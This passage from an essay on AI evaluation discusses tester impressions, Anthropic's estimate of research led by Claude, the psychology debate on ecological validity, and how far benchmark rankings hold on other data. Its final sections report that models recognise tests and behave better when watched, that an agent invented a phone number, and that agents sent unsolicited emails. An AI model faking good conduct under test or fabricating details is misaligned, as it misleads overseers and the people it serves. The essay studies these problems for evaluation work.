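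The first trial gives less reason to doubt the impressions of OpenAI's testers than Anthropic's productivity estimates. To estimate how much time AI saved, a programmer has to imagine doing the same task without it. But a tester who thinks a chatbot is flattering people can point to the reply, and others can read it and disagree.

Working closely with a model may also influence the person judging it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial, with details in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis of an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made five decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as measuring crops per hectare or per dollar spent. Without telling them, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would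 favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time, so 86% is equivalent to following it on 72% of decisions and ignoring it on the rest. About half of the analysts surveyed afterwards felt that the final recommendation was more their own idea than the AI's.

The analysts were judging farm data, not Claude, so the trial doesn't show that staff overrate the models they use. But it suggests that staff may find it hard to tell how much of a piece of work is their own, which they have to estimate when they answer a productivity survey.

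### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research

One alternative is to have a model judge the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used ratings by the company's own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

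Unlike a staff survey, the models' ratings don't depend on anyone remembering how a project went. But Anthropic's models were rating how much Anthropic's models had contributed. Who "led" a project is also a matter of opinion when a person suggests an idea, Claude designs the experiment and both interpret the results. If the same model rated both months by the same standard, the increase is more trustworthy than the 26% figure. As with any AI grader, people would need to check a sample of the ratings.

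The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If it were a share of the time the work would have taken people, and Claude did that share instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead, or smaller, if people spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures. METR had already begun an inspection, in which its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how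 they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

This finding makes the staff's impressions look more credible. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The system card for Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Anthropic's staff may have been wrong to say "four times", though output per person and the pace of model improvement are different things. But they were right that something large was happening, and some careful outsiders had been too sceptical.

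### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic's employees have reasons both to overstate and to understate what a model can do. Enthusiasm for their own product may lead them to exaggerate how much it helps. But they may be reluctant to say that it has crossed a safety threshold, because that could delay a release they have worked on for months, and many of them probably own shares in the company. A survey that asks about both productivity and safety could therefore overstate the productivity gain and understate the risk.

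Even a careful estimate can sound more reassuring in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

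Outside reviewers reduce this conflict of interest but depend on the company for access. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. By November Anthropic could remove only confidential information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely partly on the judgement of reviewers who saw evidence that readers can't see.

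### Stopping a release and approving one

OpenAI's testers gave a reason to delay a release, while Anthropic's survey helped to justify one. Testers' impressions are much better suited to delaying a release than to justifying it. A tester who finds a fault has shown that it exists, but one who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. If each person has a 10% chance of noticing a fault, 16 people working independently will all miss it 19% of the time. A false all-clear is also worse than a false alarm, because it puts a dangerous model into use, while a false alarm wastes a few days.

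There is a good argument for letting testers' objections pause a release, but not for letting their approval replace a missing test. Ordinary use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and a model is less likely to recognise it as a test. When benchmarks are saturated, a developer may have little other evidence, but it can still look for firmer measures. Those METR suggested after reviewing Opus 4.6 include how efficiently new training methods use computing power and how much the company spends on research.

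Giving testers even this much power could let a few people with strong tastes delay an update that millions of users would prefer, and managers could pick testers who rarely complain. A time limit would help with the first problem. For example, testers could pause a release for a week while someone tried to reproduce what bothered them. A manager who then went ahead with the release would have to write down why.

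Developers could also ask testers to record their verdicts before they see any scores, and later check which objections were justified. After a few dozen updates, a developer would know roughly how often its testers are right. It could then replace the invented 80% and 30% in the earlier calculation with its own figures.

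## Does a more realistic test give a more informative result?

Ordinary use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. This is a reason to make some tests resemble ordinary use, but it doesn't show that every test should resemble it as closely as possible. Psychologists argued for decades about whether laboratory experiments reveal how people think and remember outside the laboratory, and several of their arguments also apply to AI.

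### What Brunswik meant by ecological validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, with a much narrower meaning than resemblance to real life. People can't perceive an object's size directly, so they infer it from cues such as the size of its image on the retina. This cue is imperfect because a nearby cup can make a larger image than a distant bus. If someone measured both sizes for everything a person looked at in a day, the correlation between them would be the ecological validity of image size as a cue to real size. Holleman and colleagues explain that Brunswik's term described how cues relate to objects, not how good an experiment was.

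Brunswik called his advice on experiments representative design. Psychologists already tried to pick participants who represented the people they wanted to draw conclusions about, and Brunswik thought they should pick situations in the same way. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the example of research on how accurately people judge other people's character. A psychologist might recruit several hundred judges but have them all judge the same person. That could show how people judge this one person, but not how well they judge people in general.

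Representative design could be done in a laboratory. In a typical maze of the 1930s, one path always led the rat to a reward and the other never did. Brunswik objected that natural surroundings are rarely so predictable. He thought this uncertainty mattered, and in 1939 he published a laboratory experiment on how rats learn when rewards are uncertain.

According to Hammond, in about the 1970s psychologists began using "ecological validity" to mean resemblance to the real world, which he considered a corruption of both of Brunswik's ideas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical of the new meaning, since ideas change as people discuss them. It objects more to researchers using the term as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or a "cudgel" to attack other people's.

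### The argument over everyday memory

In 1978 the psychologist Ulric Neisser opened a conference on memory by attacking a century of laboratory research. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, summarise his three criticisms. Nearly everything researchers had discovered was obvious even to small children, such as that people remember more when they study for longer. Researchers had neglected interesting questions, such as why people forget appointments. They also used materials, such as lists of unrelated words, that were so unlike those of daily life that the results probably wouldn't apply outside the laboratory.

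Banaji and Crowder (1989) replied in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* that a realistic method doesn't guarantee a general result. They imagined an "everyday chemistry movement" that studied rising dough and rusting armour and rejected test tubes. In one study they criticised, a psychologist kept records of a 47-day cycling tour of Scandinavia with his wife, including how many postcards she sent. About three months later he asked her how often 27 kinds of event had happened. She did better than people who hadn't been on the trip, an unsurprising result that reveals little about how memory works.

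Banaji and Crowder contrasted this with an experiment in which people memorised invented names on a screen. The experimenters varied the gaps between repetitions and found that making each gap longer than the last helped a great deal. Nothing about the setting was realistic, but anyone learning vocabulary can use the result. Banaji and Crowder doubted that anyone could have found this effect without tight control over the timing.

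Kvavilashvili and Ellis think the reply was unfair to Neisser, who had never proposed abandoning the laboratory. He wanted experimenters to study the variables that matter in ordinary life instead of those that are easy to control, and by 1988 he was praising recent laboratory work. Most memory researchers who joined the later debate considered the two approaches complementary.

Banaji and Crowder's argument also assumes that the same laws govern memory in the laboratory and outside it, and a similar assumption may not hold for AI. Researchers know much less about what produces a language model's behaviour. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), Olawale Salaudeen suggests that the traits behind a model's behaviour may be very different from human ones. A model's success on an artificial task is therefore weaker evidence about its other abilities than a person's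 would be.

### Experiments that aren't meant to be realistic

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook pointed out that many experiments aren't meant to predict everyday behaviour. Some test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and others show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

One of his examples was Harry Harlow's experiment in which infant monkeys could choose between an artificial mother made of wire and one covered in soft cloth. The monkeys preferred the cloth mother even when only the wire one supplied milk. No wild monkey faces this choice, but the experiment counted against the theory that infants love their mothers for providing food.

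Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument for realistic AI trials, which can show that something is possible before it becomes common. An artificial test can show this too. An agent that breaks into a deliberately weakened computer in a laboratory has shown that it has some hacking skill, though not that it could break into a bank's computers.

### Which real world?

Holleman and colleagues object to the phrase "real world" because it doesn't specify a situation. They trace the problem to a quarrel in the 1890s between Edward Thorndike, who timed hungry cats escaping from boxes, and Wesley Mills, who said cats in boxes couldn't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without saying what was wrong with them.

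Holleman and colleagues make the same point about research on where people look when they are together. In one study, pairs of people baked a cake and didn't look at each other very often. We can infer little from this about a job interview, although both situations are equally real. Holleman and colleagues would prefer psychologists to study "cake-baking attention" and "interviewee-attention", and then find out what the two have in common.

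Kapoor and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators state exactly what a trial measures. Their App Store trial was realistic about Apple's forms and review process but much less so about commercial app development, because they deliberately asked for a simple app and nobody needed it to attract customers. Apple could learn a lot from the trial, but a company that wants to replace its app developers would learn little. Vague use of the term may also help explain why the reviewers of 445 benchmarks so rarely agreed on which were ecologically valid.

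### The case for benchmarks

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and narrow research and that their results often don't transfer to real use. But he also thinks they have driven much of the progress in AI, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

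A shared test lets researchers who have never met check and build on one another's work. Kapoor and colleagues mostly write about the weaknesses of benchmarks, but they cite the statistician David Donoho, who called this culture of shared testing the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

Results on a fixed test can also contradict what experts believe. Quanta Magazine describes a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. In 2012 a neural network easily beat other methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and started the boom in deep learning. Experts who judged the systems by impression might have found it easier to keep believing in the methods they already favoured.

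Control is valuable because it lets an evaluator change one thing at a time. If an agent fails while running a shop, the cause could be the model, a supplier, a confusing customer or a bad week. Banaji and Crowder thought that complicated phenomena need controlled experiments more than simple phenomena do, because so many things could explain the result.

One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* expects benchmarks to survive despite their flaws, because people will always want a quick way to tell whether a new model is better than the last.

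### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores are poor predictions of scores on other data. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one set of photographs, and 60%, 50% and 40% on another. Each model scores 30 points lower on the second set, but the order is the same, which is all a researcher needs to choose the best model.

Hardt reports that models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other datasets, although accuracy changed from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matched ImageNet's size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that ImageNet supports claims about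 rankings much better than claims about expected error rates.

*SHELF* (2026) tests whether model rankings on artificial texts carry over to natural ones. It ranks embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them, on how well they identify what library texts are about. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In an early comparison, the ranking on the artificial texts had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking on one natural collection and 0.78 with the ranking on another. With a larger group of 24 models, the rankings on the two natural collections had a correlation of 0.96 with each other.

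Even a correlation of 0.96 doesn't guarantee that the best model stays on top. If the first of 24 models fell to tenth place and the next nine each moved up by one, the rank correlation would be

1 − (6 × 90) ÷ (24 × 575) ≈ 0.96

where 90 is the sum of the squared changes in rank. A researcher who wants to know whether newer methods are generally better could live with that, but a buyer who chose the top model could not.

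Hardt thinks language models have made rankings less reliable. ImageNet researchers mostly trained their models on the same data, whereas each language model developer uses its own data. A weaker model can come first because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

Another problem with benchmarks that combine many tasks is that adding new models can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weaker models enter. They take the last two places on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average place is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

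Changing the standard of success can also change how models rank. In METR's code reviews, GPT-5 had the second-longest time horizon of five models when automatic tests judged the code, but tied for the shortest when maintainers did. Five models are too few to show how often this happens, but we can't assume the ImageNet results hold for agents.

### What realism costs

An open environment changes between trials. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the internet contains a growing number of solutions and hints that an agent can look up. If one agent fails to build a web browser this year and a newer agent succeeds next year, the newer agent may be more capable, or it may have found a detailed account of the first attempt. A sealed benchmark can give both agents the same information.

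Human help also makes the result harder to interpret. An evaluator can record every intervention, but can't know whether the agent would eventually have solved the problem alone. Two teams could also step in at different points, so one agent might look more independent only because its team waited longer to help.

Comparing agents this way is also expensive. Evaluators would need about 80 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time. At the App Store trial's $1,000 a run, that would cost about $160,000.

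A more realistic test may burden people who aren't part of it. In AI Village, a project that gives agents their own computers and goals such as raising money for charity, agents have tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A simulated inbox would have revealed the same behaviour without bothering anyone.

One practical advantage of realistic trials over benchmarks is that evaluators can fix faults sooner. If a dry run reveals a broken tool, they can fix it before or during the main run. When log analysis reveals a fault in a benchmark, the builders may need months to release a corrected version.

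### When the model knows it is a test

Realism matters most when evaluators want to know how a model will choose to behave. Kapoor and colleagues cite work from Anthropic, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research showing that leading models increasingly recognise tests without being told, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

Evaluators can look for this evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that a task seems artificial. This misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down, and AISI found that models' reasoning often left out the shortcuts they took. Evaluators can also show a model records of tests and of real use and ask it to tell them apart, but a model that can do this when asked may not think about it while working. The most direct method is to run the same task with and without signs of a test, such as an implausible company name,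 and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will observe a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

which is less than a third of the real rate. If more realistic tests reduced recognition to 20%, they would observe 8.2%.

A model that detects it is being tested can fake good conduct, but it can't fake success at a task. Bad results on tests of conduct are therefore more trustworthy than good ones. A model that lies when it detects that someone is watching may well lie at other times, whereas one that behaves well may be doing so only for the test.

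Kapoor and colleagues told their App Store agent about the evaluation. They consider hiding a test from leading models "increasingly a lost cause", especially since they publish their plans, which a future agent could find. Telling the agent also let them explain which requests for help would count against it. They feared that without this explanation, the agent might avoid asking for help it needed and look less capable than it was.

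This was a sensible choice for a test of ability, but it made the trial less informative about conduct. The agent invented a phone number even though it knew it was being evaluated, so that finding is still valid. Its good behaviour elsewhere in the trial is weaker evidence of how it would behave for an ordinary customer.

### Using each kind of test to check the other

A memory study described by Banaji and Crowder combined control and realism in a simple way. Laboratory experiments had shown that people soon forget the exact wording of a text but remember its meaning. A psychologist called Wanner then gave people instructions for an experiment that did not exist, and unexpectedly tested their memory of one of the sentences. The effect was even stronger than in the laboratory, and Wanner would probably not have known to look for it without the earlier work.

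*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) makes a similar check on AI, comparing algorithms that make predictions from health data on randomly generated tasks and on tasks that matter to clinicians, in two datasets. It scores each algorithm by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algorithms' ranking was largely the same on both kinds of task, and even across the two datasets.

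A researcher looking for a better algorithm may therefore not need to spend months choosing clinically meaningful tasks, but the paper acknowledges that a hospital deciding whether to use an algorithm for a particular purpose still does. The paper calls its conclusions across datasets preliminary because it used only two. Even the meaningful tasks were predictions on existing data, so the study didn't test whether the ranking would hold in a hospital, where doctors can misread or ignore a prediction.

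A realistic trial of an agent can raise a question that a controlled test can then answer. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using open-world evaluations to find tasks that agents still can't do, and then building benchmarks from them. The same approach would work for the invented phone number. They suspect they encouraged the agent to invent it by counting its requests for help, but one run isn't enough to tell. An evaluator could give an agent 200 forms, each missing a detail that only the user knows, and warn it for a random half of them that unnecessary questions will count against it. If the agent invented details much more often after the warning, the evaluator could change the instructions and rerun the App Store trial.
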